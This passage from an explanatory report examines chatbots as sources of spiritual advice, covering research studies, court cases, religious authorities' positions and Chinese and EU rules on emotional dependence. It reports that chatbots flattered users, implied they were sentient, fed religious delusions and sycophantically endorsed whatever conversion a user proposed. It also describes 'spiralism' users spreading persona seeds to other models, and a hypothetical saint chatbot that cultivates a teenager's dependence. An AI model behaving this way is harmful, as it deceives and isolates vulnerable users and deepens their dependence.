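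Much of the link seems to exist because religious people ask more sources for moral advice in general. The researchers estimated that this habit accounted for roughly 70% of the link in the first survey and 45% in the second. Seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities accounted for a little over a fifth in each. Neither seeing AI as humanlike nor tending to defer to authority made a clear difference once the researchers took the other factors into account.

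The result on trusted authority comes closest to measuring borrowed authority, but it is weak evidence. The question was about chatbots in general, so the answers don't show what happens when a chatbot calls itself a priest. In the second survey, the link between religious practice and trust in AI's authority was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for demographics. People answered each survey only once, so their trust may have resulted from frequent use rather than caused it.

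The surveys also give some reason to doubt that chatbots are replacing clergy and friends. Among religiously active people, those with better access to other advisers tended to ask AI more often, although this pattern did not appear when the study measured religiosity and interest in AI advice in other ways. Zheng and colleagues conclude that people add AI to the advisers they already have. That may be true on average but not for a widow who has stopped going to church and now asks only a chatbot. The surveys didn't measure emotional dependence, so they can't show how common her situation is.

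### The case for access and privacy

Kripa Vaidyanathan, the woman in Chennai, lost her 27-year-old niece in a car crash in 2024. A well-known guru told the niece's grieving mother that the death was the work of karma and an opportunity to connect with her inner nature, which Vaidyanathan found cruel. The family turned to ChatGPT, which she said made it easier to look for peace of mind because it was "not judging you". They later found a kinder guru, so in their case the chatbot helped for a time without replacing human guidance.

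Other people have no suitable adviser to return to, perhaps because they live hours from the nearest temple or cannot pay a guru. Bucar thinks that clergy sex abuse scandals have added to a wider distrust of religious authorities, which makes chatbots seem less biased and less likely to do harm. A woman whose priest abused her may still want to pray, and a chatbot lets her ask how without facing another priest.

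A user can ask a chatbot a question without her family or congregation knowing, but the chatbot's operator may store the conversation. A church's chatbot may also ask for contact details, as Apostle Stephen did. For someone whose congregation would shun her for doubting, a leak could be worse than an awkward talk with a minister.

The evidence for these benefits is also mostly testimony, since none of the companion trials tested a scripture chatbot or a digital guru.

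Chaplains, who provide spiritual care in hospitals and similar places, are divided about using AI in their own work. *Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care* (Winiger and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then reconsider. Of the 149 specialists invited, including chaplains, managers and ethicists, 102 completed the first round and 83 the second.

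Of the panellists who gave an opinion, 95% agreed that AI can already help with administrative and routine tasks, but only 42% thought it can help with direct patient work, and the same share thought it can help with rituals. Among the benefits on which they reached consensus, the panellists ranked improved screening and triage highest. They ranked loss of human connection as the greatest risk, and 46% judged that the benefits outweigh the risks.

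The panel's judgment is informed, but it is about professional care, where a trained person could supervise the AI. The man with the guilty conscience is using an app alone. The specialists also have a professional interest in keeping direct care human, and the study collected their opinions without following any patients.

### When general assistants leave religion out

When a believer asks a general assistant about grief, it may not suggest talking to clergy. On 26 May 2026, a consortium of four religious universities led by Brigham Young University (BYU) released three studies on faith and AI, including one that tests for this kind of omission.

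Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked 27 models 150 questions on which religion might have something to offer, such as "How to practice forgiveness?" None of the questions mentioned religion. Another model checked each answer for any reference to a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader, and counted even meditation. About 8% of the answers contained such a reference.

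The researchers also asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect a religious reference in answers to such questions. For questions about grief, people expected one 59% of the time and models gave one 16%, according to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith*. For ethics, the figures were 45% and 5%.

The comparison exaggerates the gap. Wingate and colleagues began with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which people's expectations and the models' answers differed most. The survey also asked about conversations "between two ordinary people" and never mentioned AI. People might expect a friend to bring up God but not want ChatGPT to. The survey respondents' average answer was "maybe".

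The scoring has problems too. In one published example, the model received no credit although it suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor", who arguably counts as a religious leader. The paper also contradicts itself on whether models mention religion more often or less often when the subject is grief. The paper is still good evidence that models rarely raise religion unprompted, but it is poor evidence of how often users would like them to.

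In researchers' informal tests, models often suggested turning to a friend, teacher or coach but rarely to a pastor, priest or imam. This matters for dependence because a lonely believer could find human company in a congregation. An assistant could ask whether users have a faith community before suggesting one, to avoid preaching to those who don't.

### Which conversions models encourage

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), the consortium's second study, tested what models tell people who are thinking of changing religion. The simulated user wrote that he had belonged to one religion all his life, was "feeling drawn toward" another and wanted the model's thoughts. The researchers used 14 categories of belief, including atheism and agnosticism, which gives 182 combinations of old and new belief. They put each combination to 20 models and collected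 3,640 replies.

GPT 5.4 scored the replies from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). Six people also scored a sample of 28 replies, and their average closely matched GPT 5.4's scores. A model that treated all religions alike would encourage a move from Judaism to Buddhism about as much as the reverse.

None of the models did this consistently. On average they favoured joining over leaving for Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, but leaving over joining for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The pattern varied between models. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated Buddhism favourably, while GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.20 treated it unfavourably. Grok 4.20 was the most uneven overall.

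A chatbot can treat religions differently without being unfair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user about Jehovah's Witnesses, citing failed prophecies and the psychological harm of leaving. A careful human adviser might mention the same things. Some religions don't accept converts, so an answer that discourages converting may be accurate. Israelsen and colleagues therefore don't call the differences bias, although BYU's announcement does.

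The finding more relevant to dependence may be that models from every developer except Anthropic leaned towards encouraging whichever change the user proposed. Israelsen and colleagues suggest this may reflect sycophancy. A chatbot could support someone who wants to leave her religion in the middle of a family quarrel, even though it would have supported the opposite move just as readily. But the researchers tested only single replies to an imaginary user with no history, so it is unknown whether such replies change what anyone does.

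The third study, *Religious Bias in LLMs is Significantly Understudied* (Carty, Fulda and Reade, 2026), reviewed more than 12,000 papers on bias in language models. According to BYU, only 0.2% of them, or roughly 25, dealt with religious bias. The consortium has an interest in drawing attention to this gap, but it is right that very little research exists.

### Spiritual delusion

Spiritual delusion is a separate problem from dependence, because a user can depend on a chatbot while knowing that it is software. A delusion is a belief that doesn't change when the person meets contrary evidence. Psychiatrists don't normally apply the term to beliefs that a person's religious community shares, so a Hindu who prays with GitaGPT is not deluded.

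*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 categories of message and used a language model to apply them. The model agreed with the majority of human reviewers in about 78% of the cases checked.

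All 19 users had discussed awakening, consciousness or other metaphysical themes with the chatbot. That category is broad enough to include talk of superintelligence, so most of these users weren't religious in the ordinary sense. Nine, for example, had developed pseudoscientific theories, but one tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite several religions. Four believed they had supernatural powers, and six performed verbal or behavioural rituals.

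The chatbots often supported these beliefs. In 37.5% of their messages they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% they implied that they were sentient. Conversations ran more than 50% longer on average after a message implying sentience than after other messages. This correlation may not be causal, because a user who already believes the chatbot is sentient has more reason to keep talking.

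*A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that he might be Jesus reincarnated. He was in a manic episode at the time, and mania can produce religious delusions without any chatbot, so it is hard to identify the cause of his delusion. If his account is correct, the chatbot may have made the delusion worse without starting it.

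### Spiralism

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), the researcher Adele Lopez described a pattern she found after looking through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts on Reddit and other sites. Users believed that a chatbot persona had awakened, and they worked to spread it. Their posts kept returning to spirals, recursion and enlightenment, so Lopez called the belief spiralism.

CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes how users spread chatbot personas. They share "seeds", which encourage other people's chatbots to behave the same way. They also save "spores", collections of information that define a persona, so they can recreate it on another model, for instance after moving from GPT-4o to Claude. Some start online communities or publish manifestos. A simple explanation is that a language model continues the kind of text it receives, so a page of mystical writing about spirals tends to produce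 more of the same.

Seeking spiritual guidance from a chatbot may overlap with depending on it. Some of the users whose logs Moore and colleagues studied also devised rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot between sessions. Like the people who grieved for Soulmate, they feared losing a particular companion. They also believed it was conscious, so losing it could feel like a death they had a duty to prevent.

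Lopez thinks that psychosis is the exception and that many cases are fairly benign, but she wrote in a later comment that she had tried to say "most instances are not harmful" and couldn't do so honestly. She thinks most adherents take spiralism at least somewhat seriously and feel hopeful about it, partly because the chatbot has inflated their self-importance. These impressions come from her own careful reading of public posts, without clinical interviews.

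### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Moore and colleagues found delusions in all 19 of their logs because they had excluded logs without signs of them. They also recruited participants through a support group and journalists, who hear mainly from people with serious problems. The researchers warn that such experiences may be rare. The logs are useful for studying how a delusion develops over thousands of messages, but not for estimating how many users develop one.

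Lopez's search has the opposite gap, because it covered only people who posted publicly. If she had confirmed 1,000 adherents among ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be one in 800,000. The true rate could be many times higher, since most people don't publish their conversations, or lower, since some posters may be role-playing or running several accounts. CivAI's estimate that about 30% of cases lead to some kind of project doesn't help determine the rate, since it counts only people who already have a spiral persona.

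To reliably estimate how often chatbot use leads to religious delusions, researchers would need a random sample of users and clinical interviews with those who showed warning signs. They would also need to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots, because some non-users develop religious delusions too.

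## Rules for chatbots that give religious advice

None of the chatbot laws described so far specifically regulates religious advice. The text of California's SB 1119 on GovBuddy does not mention religion, and Illinois's therapy law mentions religion only in an exemption. Some lesser-known statute may go further, but there are good reasons to expect very few such laws.

One reason is that states control much professional advice through licences. A state can stop a chatbot from calling itself a doctor because the state decides who may practise medicine. No US state licenses priests, imams or gurus, so the chatbot "Father Justin" did not take a legally protected title. Lawmakers were also reacting to particular deaths, and the best-known cases involved companion characters and general assistants. The biggest obstacle is constitutional, because US courts refuse to decide whether religious advice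 is right.

### Illinois's exemption for religious counselling

The Illinois General Assembly excluded religious counselling from its therapy law on three conditions. A member of the clergy, a pastoral counsellor or another religious leader must provide the counselling as part of their religious duties, it must be explicitly faith-based, and nobody may present it as therapy or clinical mental health care.

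A chatbot probably fails the first condition, since software is not a religious leader. But the ban applies only to therapy, so an app that explains how to pray after a divorce needs no exemption. An app that advertises "Christ-centred treatment for depression" would need one and probably wouldn't qualify.

The uncertain cases lie between these two. The Act defines therapy partly as a service that "improves" mental health, and a prayer that lifts someone's despair arguably does that. A priest who offers the prayer is clearly exempt, but an app that offers it may be covered unless "improve" is read narrowly. A church whose pastor wrote and reviewed the chatbot's answers might argue that the pastor is providing the counselling, but the Act doesn't address that situation.

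### Why courts reject claims of clergy malpractice

Malpractice law holds professionals to the standard of care in their field. If courts applied it to clergy, they could apply a similar standard to a chatbot that does a minister's work. Church Law & Tax's *Pastor, Church & Law* calls the Supreme Court of California's *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) the most significant ruling on clergy malpractice.

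Kenneth Nally, 24, belonged to a large Protestant church in Los Angeles County and discussed his troubles with its pastors. He died by suicide in 1979, about three weeks after an earlier attempt. His parents sued the church and four pastors. An appeals court held that counsellors who are not therapists, whether religious or secular, must refer suicidal people to someone qualified to help. The state's highest court reversed that decision. It threw out the suit unanimously and ruled 5 to 2 that such counsellors have no duty to refer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suit Blaming Suicide on Clergy Malpractice Killed*.

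Most of the majority's reasons had little to do with religion. California courts had imposed a duty to prevent suicide only on hospitals and psychiatrists treating the person. Several doctors had seen Nally in his last weeks, and his parents had turned down advice to have him admitted to a psychiatric hospital. The judges also feared that the threat of lawsuits would discourage people from offering free help. They then added that, because so many religions hold different views, a duty of care for pastors would be impractical and "quite possibly unconstitutional", though they did not decide the constitutional question.

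Courts in other states have generally refused to recognise clergy malpractice too, but clergy can still be sued on other grounds. In *Destefano v. Grabrian*, also decided in 1988, Colorado's supreme court rejected a malpractice claim against a priest who had an affair with a woman he was counselling. It let a claim for breach of trust go ahead, because a court can condemn that conduct without taking a view on Catholic teaching.

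*Nally* would protect a religious app less than it protects a pastor. The majority stressed that the pastors' help was voluntary and noncommercial, whereas many apps charge a subscription. The ruling also concerned a duty that judges had created, but legislatures can create duties too, and California has since done so for chatbots. A California pastor still has no general duty under *Nally* to refer a suicidal parishioner, but a church that offers a companion chatbot must have a protocol that refers suicidal users to a crisis service.

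### The bar on judging doctrine

The clearest statement of the constitutional rule comes from *United States v. Ballard* (1944). The Ballard family, who led a movement called "I AM", said they had supernatural powers to heal. Federal prosecutors charged them with fraud for using these claims to raise money by mail. The US Supreme Court held that a jury could not consider whether the family's religious claims were true. Justice William Douglas wrote, "Men may believe what they cannot prove." The trial judge had instead asked the jury whether the Ballards honestly believed what they said, and the Court did not overturn that approach.

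Religious groups still have to obey ordinary laws, because the Supreme Court held in *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990) that the Constitution does not normally excuse anyone from a neutral law that applies to everybody. Some states give religious practice more protection by statute. A church could also object that SB 1119 exempts colleges and employers but not churches. Since 2020, the Supreme Court has been more receptive to complaints that a law treats secular activities better than religious ones.

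Put together, these cases support the following argument:

1. The state may not decide whether a religious teaching is true.
2. To judge whether religious advice is good, a court usually has to decide what is true or what the religion really requires.
3. So the state cannot set a general standard for religious advice, whether a person or a chatbot gives it.
4. The state may enforce neutral rules against religious organisations if it can tell whether they broke them without judging doctrine.
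5. It can do this for impersonation, payment, manipulative design and crisis response.
6. So it may regulate those matters in a religious chatbot as it does in any other.

The second premise has exceptions. If an app claims that a particular bishop approved it, a court can ask the bishop. If it attributes an invented verse to the Quran, anyone can check the text. Consumer law can probably deal with such claims when they help to sell the product.

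The third premise may hold even though a chatbot has no beliefs, and so no religious freedom, because its users and operator may have both. A company that sells conversations with Krishna purely for profit has a weaker claim to religious freedom than a temple does. The bar on judging doctrine still protects the company, because it limits what a court may decide, whoever is being sued.

The fifth premise is the most doubtful. Many religions ask people to pray every day, feel guilt, give money and trust in a unique relationship with God. These practices sound like manipulative design when described in the language of chatbot law. A regulator can often avoid this problem by asking whether the chatbot is directing the user's devotion to God or to itself. Unlike religious advice to pray every night, a message telling the user to open the app every night is a way of retaining customers.

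### A chatbot that says it is God

Suppose an adult in California pays $10 a month for an app whose chatbot says, "I am God. I made you, and I am speaking to you now."

California requires a notice that a companion chatbot is "artificially generated and not human" if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Few people would mistake a chatbot claiming to be God for a human, so the operator may not need to give the notice. The reasonable-person test also gives little protection to a user in a manic episode who has come to believe the chatbot is God. A notice saying only "you are not talking to a human" would not contradict that belief, so it needs to say that the user is talking to software.

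A state could require a religious app to disclose that its chatbot is software, because that is not a theological claim. Even a group that sincerely worshipped an AI system could accept that disclosure. But the state could not require the app to add "and therefore this is not God".

For minors, SB 1119's ban on claims to be sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human will go further. A chatbot that speaks as a god who loves and created the user seems to claim at least consciousness. The word "human" is harder to apply, because most Christians believe Jesus was both God and human. A court would have to rule on theology to decide whether "I am Jesus" is a claim to be human. The court can avoid this by relying on the ban on claims of consciousness.

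Charging users raises the fraud issue in *Ballard*. A prosecutor could not prove fraud by showing that the chatbot is not God, but she could prove it by showing that the company kept subscription fees it had promised to an orphanage. Under the approach that *Ballard* left standing, she might also succeed by showing insincerity. Since a chatbot has no beliefs to be sincere about, she would need evidence about the owners, such as internal messages showing that they thought their claims were nonsense.

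The crisis rules work best here. If a user writes that he wants to die and be with God, the operator must refer him to a crisis service. The law does not require the chatbot to tell him what happens after death. That question also arose in *Nally*, where the parents complained that a pastor had told their son that "a person who is once saved is always saved". A court would struggle to penalise that answer because many Protestants hold that doctrine. But a chatbot that told a user to come to heaven tonight would be encouraging suicide, which anyone can recognise without relying on theology.

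This leaves a large gap for adults. If a chatbot told a healthy man that God wanted him to leave his wife and give up his friends, it would probably break none of the rules discussed here, even if he obeyed.

### A saint who wants a 15-year-old back every evening

SB 1119 gives minors much more protection. Suppose a 15-year-old boy uses an app that lets Catholics talk to chatbots playing saints, and he tells one that he stole money from his grandmother. The chatbot replies that God forgives him, that their bond lets it know his soul as nobody on earth can, and that he must return every evening so that it can carry his guilt. The next time he opens the app, it says that it grieved while he was away.

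The app is probably a companion chatbot under California law because it talks like a person and sustains a relationship. Its operator would have to comply with the law even if the operator were a parish. From July 2027, the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent several of the saint's remarks.

| What the saint does | Likely result under SB 1119 |
|---|---|
| Claims to know his soul because of their bond | Forbidden as a claim of understanding based on a special relationship |
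| Tells him to return every evening | Forbidden as a suggestion that he needs to return frequently |
| Says it grieved | Forbidden as a claim to be capable of emotion |
| Offers to carry his guilt each night | Probably forbidden as encouraging reliance for emotional support |
| Speaks as a person who once lived | Possibly forbidden as a claim to be human |
| Tells him that God forgives him | Not covered |

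The clause on special relationships covers claims of understanding, so it might not apply if the saint said only that God had brought the two of them together. The ban on urging a child to return is easier to enforce. The operator might reply that Catholics are supposed to pray daily, but the boy can do that without the app.

A chatbot playing a saint arguably presents itself as human when it says "when I was a boy in Padua, I stole too," because a saint is a human being who has died. An operator could reduce this risk by having the chatbot talk about the saint in the third person. That would also make the character less compelling, which may be better for a 15-year-old user.

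The rules could miss one dangerous reply. Suppose the saint told the boy that he needn't speak to a priest because he had already confessed to the chatbot. SB 1119 forbids discouraging a child from taking "health or safety concerns" to a suitable adult, but a theft from a grandmother is neither. It also forbids telling a child to hide his use of the chatbot, which the saint did not do. The reply would cut the boy off from an adult who could help, and the state would have to use the more general clause about emotional reliance.

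The default settings might help him more than the conduct rules. With persistent memory off, the saint could not bring up the theft the next evening, and with notifications off, the app could not alert him that his saint was waiting. The operator also could not use his confession to choose advertisements for him.

This conversation is also less private than a confession. Catholic law forbids a priest to reveal what he hears in confession, and California lets penitents keep such conversations with clergy out of court, but an app is not a member of the clergy. SB 1119 also leaves parents free to request their child's data under the state's privacy law, so his mother might read what he told the saint.

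The operator could hardly claim to have taken reasonable measures if it had written hidden instructions for the character to bond with users and get them to return every day.

### What religious bodies tell their followers

The Catholic Church, unlike the state, can tell a Catholic boy that a chatbot has no power to forgive sins. Church law allows only a priest to absolve, and that rule is much older than chatbots.

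The Vatican's main document on AI, *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), comes from its departments for doctrine and for culture and education. It permits AI as a tool, including to help people form real connections with one another. But it holds that AI can only simulate relationships, so nobody should misrepresent it as a person. It warns that children who get used to chatbots may come to treat people in the same transactional way. It also warns against looking to AI for the meaning that people can find only in God. It compares this to idolatry and says AI may be more tempting than an idol of wood or stone because it seems to answer.

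In his encyclical (a formal papal letter) *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) takes a similar view of technology in general. He writes that it is not "inherently evil" but is "never neutral", because it takes on the character of the people who make, fund, regulate and use it. On that view, a Catholic app built on a commercial model also reflects the choices of the company that trained the model. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reports that Leo wants governments and technology leaders to act before AI weakens human relationships and critical thinking.

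Protestant churches have no single authority, and many do not reserve forgiveness to clergy, so the limit on what chatbots may do is less obvious. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, asked AI users in a 2023 resolution to be honest and transparent and not to deceive others for gain. A 2019 evangelical statement organised by the convention's policy arm rejects giving technology a human identity or moral agency. These principles count against a chatbot that poses as a pastor, but they do not bind Baptist congregations, which govern themselves. The World Council of Churches, which has many Protestant and Orthodox members, called in 2023 for governments to regulate AI quickly, which they can do for manipulative design but not for bad theology.

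The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints published principles in 2024 for its own use of AI. The church says AI should support people's connection with God, not replace it. It promises to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to protect sacred and personal information. *When the Faithful Ask AI for Help* (Lyon, 2026) quotes David Bednar, one of the church's apostles, warning that AI may "replace meaningful human interaction".

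In Islam, a believer can ask God for forgiveness without a cleric, but a formal ruling on religious law should come from a mufti, a qualified scholar. Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state body that issues such rulings, devoted its 2025 international conference to muftis and AI. Its grand mufti holds that AI may assist a mufti but cannot replace one. Judaism also relies on qualified people to give rulings and has no central authority over them. In 2019, the law committee of the Rabbinical Assembly, which represents Conservative rabbis, approved an opinion on AI. The opinion predates chatbots like ChatGPT and deals largely with responsibility for what autonomous machines do.

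Hinduism has no central authority either. The Associated Press reports that many Hindus consider a guru necessary for *moksha*, or liberation from the cycle of rebirth. Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk whom Anis interviewed, thinks AI may help with information and training but "can't actually transmit spirituality". He speaks only for himself, and some gurus have launched their own chatbots.

These authorities mostly agree that chatbots may give information but may not perform acts that a tradition reserves for a person, such as absolving sins, issuing religious rulings or initiating people. This gives believers a clear answer about confession but does less about dependence, which can grow out of ordinary conversation. For example, a Catholic boy could know that a chatbot playing a saint cannot absolve him and still talk to it every night.

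### How few churches have a policy

Believers are more likely to hear guidance on chatbots from their own congregation than from a document issued in Rome or Cairo, but few American congregations have issued anything formal. In November 2026, Mbah reported in *Many churches lack AI policies despite widespread support among pastors, study finds* on an online survey of 442 US Protestant pastors by Barna, a Christian research firm. In the survey, 4% of pastors (about 18) said their church had an official AI policy, 17% said it had informal guidance, and 79% said it had neither.

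Barna carried out the survey in December 2025, so some churches may have acted since. Nearly all the pastors (94%) thought churches should offer some guidance, with 45% preferring a written policy and 49% informal guidelines. Most already used AI, largely to explore ideas or do research, so many of the policies they have in mind may be more about sermons and office work than lonely parishioners.

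Pastors and churchgoers disagree sharply about using AI for spiritual counselling. Only 10% of pastors felt positive about it, compared with 47% of practising Christians in separate Barna research. Zheng and colleagues also noticed that religious institutions tend to resist AI, while believers may be open to its guidance. Pastors who assume that their congregations share their distaste may see no need to raise the subject.

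In a survey of *U.S. Catholic* readers, 38% had asked a chatbot about faith, but only 16% would be comfortable telling one something they wouldn't tell a priest, pastor or mentor (Hunter, 2026, *Should you heed AI's spiritual advice?*). Readers chose whether to respond, so the figures may not represent Catholics generally.

### What developers' rules cover

Developers' general rules apply to religious conversations too. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the company's models to be objective by default and to describe the main positions fairly where people disagree. But a business that builds on the models can give them a persona and a viewpoint. The same model might therefore compare Hindu and Christian ideas of forgiveness in ChatGPT and speak as Krishna in another company's app.

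The rules for teenagers are stricter. OpenAI's ban on encouraging emotional dependence or implying that ChatGPT has feelings would rule out much of what the saint said to the boy. Character.AI's closure of open-ended chat to minors should prevent him from talking to saints on that platform, provided the company identifies him as a minor. Because these protections depend on his age, an adult who confides in the same saint is much less protected.

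Requiring neutrality also doesn't guarantee it. The studies led by Brigham Young University found that models rarely bring up religion unprompted and treat some conversions more favourably than others. Brown (2026) points out in *Is AI really neutral about religion?* that the models' answers can still sound objective. A believer who knows she is using a Catholic chatbot can allow for its viewpoint, but this is harder with an assistant that seems to have none.

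PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026) reports that executives have begun to consult leaders of several faiths because they accept that laboratories can't settle moral questions about AI on their own. Advice on making a model morally good doesn't by itself set a rule for what the model should do when someone asks it for absolution.

### Proposals from churches and researchers

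Lyon argues that religious communities should run their own chatbots, a system he calls "governed AI". The chatbot would answer only from doctrinal material that the community had approved. Named people would review it, trace its errors and correct them. For questions beyond its abilities, it would send the user to a pastor, a friend or a congregation. Lyon has a commercial interest in the idea because he founded and runs Solace, which sells such systems to churches.

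Accountability is the best part of the proposal. When a general assistant gets a doctrine wrong, probably nobody responsible for that doctrine will notice. A church that runs its own chatbot will probably correct the error, as Catholic Answers did with Father Justin. The law also allows a church to judge whether a doctrine is right, which a court may not do.

Lyon's own example shows that users would give up balanced answers to disputed questions. He complains that the answers from several general models did not state plainly that Latter-day Saints are Christians. DeepSeek's answer was that it depended on the definition, followed by both the Latter-day Saint view and the traditional Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant one. That is a fair account of a real dispute. A chatbot run by the Latter-day Saints would presumably answer yes, which is reasonable as long as users know who runs it.

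Church control could also make dependence worse, because a lonely believer has more reason to trust a chatbot that her own church has approved. Lyon recognises part of this danger, writing that a system with better doctrine but no way to send people to a bishop or friend would be only "a more polished version" of the problem. He also cites Anthropic research in which spirituality had the highest share of flattering responses, at 38%. Limiting a chatbot's sources would not by itself stop it from agreeing with everything the user says. Cost is another obstacle. Most congregations spend less than 2% of their budgets on technology, so Lyon wants denominations to take on the work instead.

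*Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025), a commentary from the US research organisation RAND, recommends action by three groups. Companies should resist pressure to release products quickly and look for harms first. Social and computer scientists should study together how AI affects different groups and which safeguards they need. Religious leaders should help shape how chatbots deal with faith. These aims are sensible, but the commentary proposes no testable standard for companies and no penalty for ignoring its advice. According to the commentary, companies also have strong financial reasons to make chatbots more appealing, so there is reason to doubt that they would follow the advice voluntarily.

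Other researchers propose changing how chatbots answer. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examines how people treat a chatbot as an all-knowing authority on personal questions, such as whether to leave a partner. In 68,000 prompts from public datasets, this use grew between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. The team also analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, many of whom had not realised how often they used chatbots this way and were unhappy when they saw the analysis. The paper proposes that models help users deliberate instead of deciding for them, and that users learn other ways of asking. The study covers personal questions in general, but the religious press has reported the same concern. Barone's *As people turn to AI for spiritual guidance* describes experts' warnings in September 2026 that people who take questions of grief, morality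 and meaning to AI may become emotionally dependent on it.

In such a reply to the boy who stole from his grandmother, the chatbot might explain what Catholics believe about forgiveness, tell him that an AI cannot absolve him, and ask how he could return the money and whom he could tell. This would be consistent with both SB 1119 and *Antiqua et Nova*. Some believers would find the reply evasive because they want a religious adviser to tell them what to do.

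Of Lyon's ideas, referring users to a person relates most directly to dependence. A church could test this by checking whether users who get such a referral are more likely to speak to a pastor or attend a service than users who get only an answer. Lyon's article gives no such figures for Solace's systems.

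## Limits on fostering dependence in users of any age

Most of the rules against fostering dependence protect only minors. From July 2027, operators in California will have to try to stop a companion chatbot from telling a minor that it grieved while the minor was away, but it may still say this to adults. For adults, American states mostly require a notice that the chatbot is AI and a referral in a crisis. China has adopted rules on dependence that also cover adults. The European Union bans some kinds of manipulation by AI, and the European Commission has proposed a broader ban.

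### China's measures on human-like AI

On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued interim measures on human-like interactive services. The measures took effect on 15 July and cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and manner of speaking to offer the public sustained emotional interaction, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, concludes that the measures probably don't apply to operators based abroad.

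Tools for customer service, question answering, work, study and research are exempt if they involve no sustained emotional interaction. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who has talked to her smart speaker every day for two years. She asks it about the weather and what to wear, and thanks it. A speaker that only answers such questions is probably exempt, but the measures could apply if it began consoling her every evening.

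Operators may not pander to users so much that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage the users' real relationships. The clause links these harms, so a regulator may have to show damaged relationships as well as dependence. A separate clause is easier to violate because it forbids operators from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' minds or induce dependence, whether or not they succeed.

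The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), on 27 December 2025. Singer and Sheehan (2026) warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* that the draft could place heavy new burdens on the makers of companions and chatbots. The final text relaxes several of the draft's duties and tightens others.

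| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any emotional interaction with human-like AI | Sustained emotional interaction only |
| Detecting dependence | Assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and intervene in cases of addiction | Be able to warn of dependence, and show a notice on finding signs of it |
| Long sessions | After two hours, a prompt to pause | Every two hours, a reminder to watch the time |
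| Leaving | Stop promptly when asked, and do not obstruct | The same, with an express ban on prolonging the conversation to delay an exit |
| Suicidal users | A member of staff takes over the conversation, and the operator contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The operator intervenes, for example by offering help, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Guardian's consent for all emotional companionship | No virtual relatives or partners, and guardian's consent under 14 for other services |
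| Older users | No simulated relatives | No such ban, but guidance and risk warnings |
| Fines under the measures | None | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

The change on detection matters most for adults. The draft would have required operators to gauge how dependent their users were, which means searching intimate conversations for signs of dependence. The final text protects privacy better, but operators that search less will find fewer dependent users. Neither version defines dependence. When an operator finds signs of it, the required response is a conspicuous notice, such as a pop-up, that the replies come from AI, which many attached users already know.

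The two-hour reminder applies to everyone, although Latham & Watkins' table lists it among the duties toward users who show signs of dependence. As with the American break reminders, no trial has shown that it reduces dependence.

The farewell experiment gives the exit rule better support. If a chatbot hints at "one more thing" when a user tries to leave, China's ban on delaying an exit by continuing the conversation would cover it more clearly than Connecticut's list of feigned emotions does. But the duty begins when a user asks to leave, for example by closing a window, speaking a command or typing a keyword. A user who writes "I should get to bed" may not count as having asked.

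Dropping the human takeover spares operators from keeping trained staff available at all hours, but a suicidal user may never reach a person through the app. Both versions require the operator to call a guardian or emergency contact for a suicidal user of any age. The draft would have required operators to collect those contacts at registration only from minors and older users. The final text has operators ask every user for them, along with such details as age. It has no express exception for a contact who is the source of the danger, such as a violent husband.

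The final text no longer lets parents decide which companions their teenagers can use. A 15-year-old cannot have a virtual girlfriend even if his parents agree, but he can talk to other companions without their consent.

The fines are small for a large technology company, so the power to order an operator to stop the service is a more serious threat. Companies seem to have acted early. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reported on the day the measures took effect that the operators of Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of the main Chinese chatbots, had recently announced the suspension of their AI agent features. Nothing published so far shows whether users have become less dependent.

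Chinese critics have objected to the measures for different reasons. Zhang (2026), in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, wants policymakers to find ways to support people who seek comfort, because restrictions leave that need unmet. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticize the use of a single standard to decide who is vulnerable and propose also considering mental state. Their criticism is reasonable, because a severely depressed man of 35 may need more protection than a cheerful woman of 78. But to apply their test, an operator would have to learn more about its users' mental states.

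### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, and two of the bans could apply to companions. Under the first, an authority would have to establish four things:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
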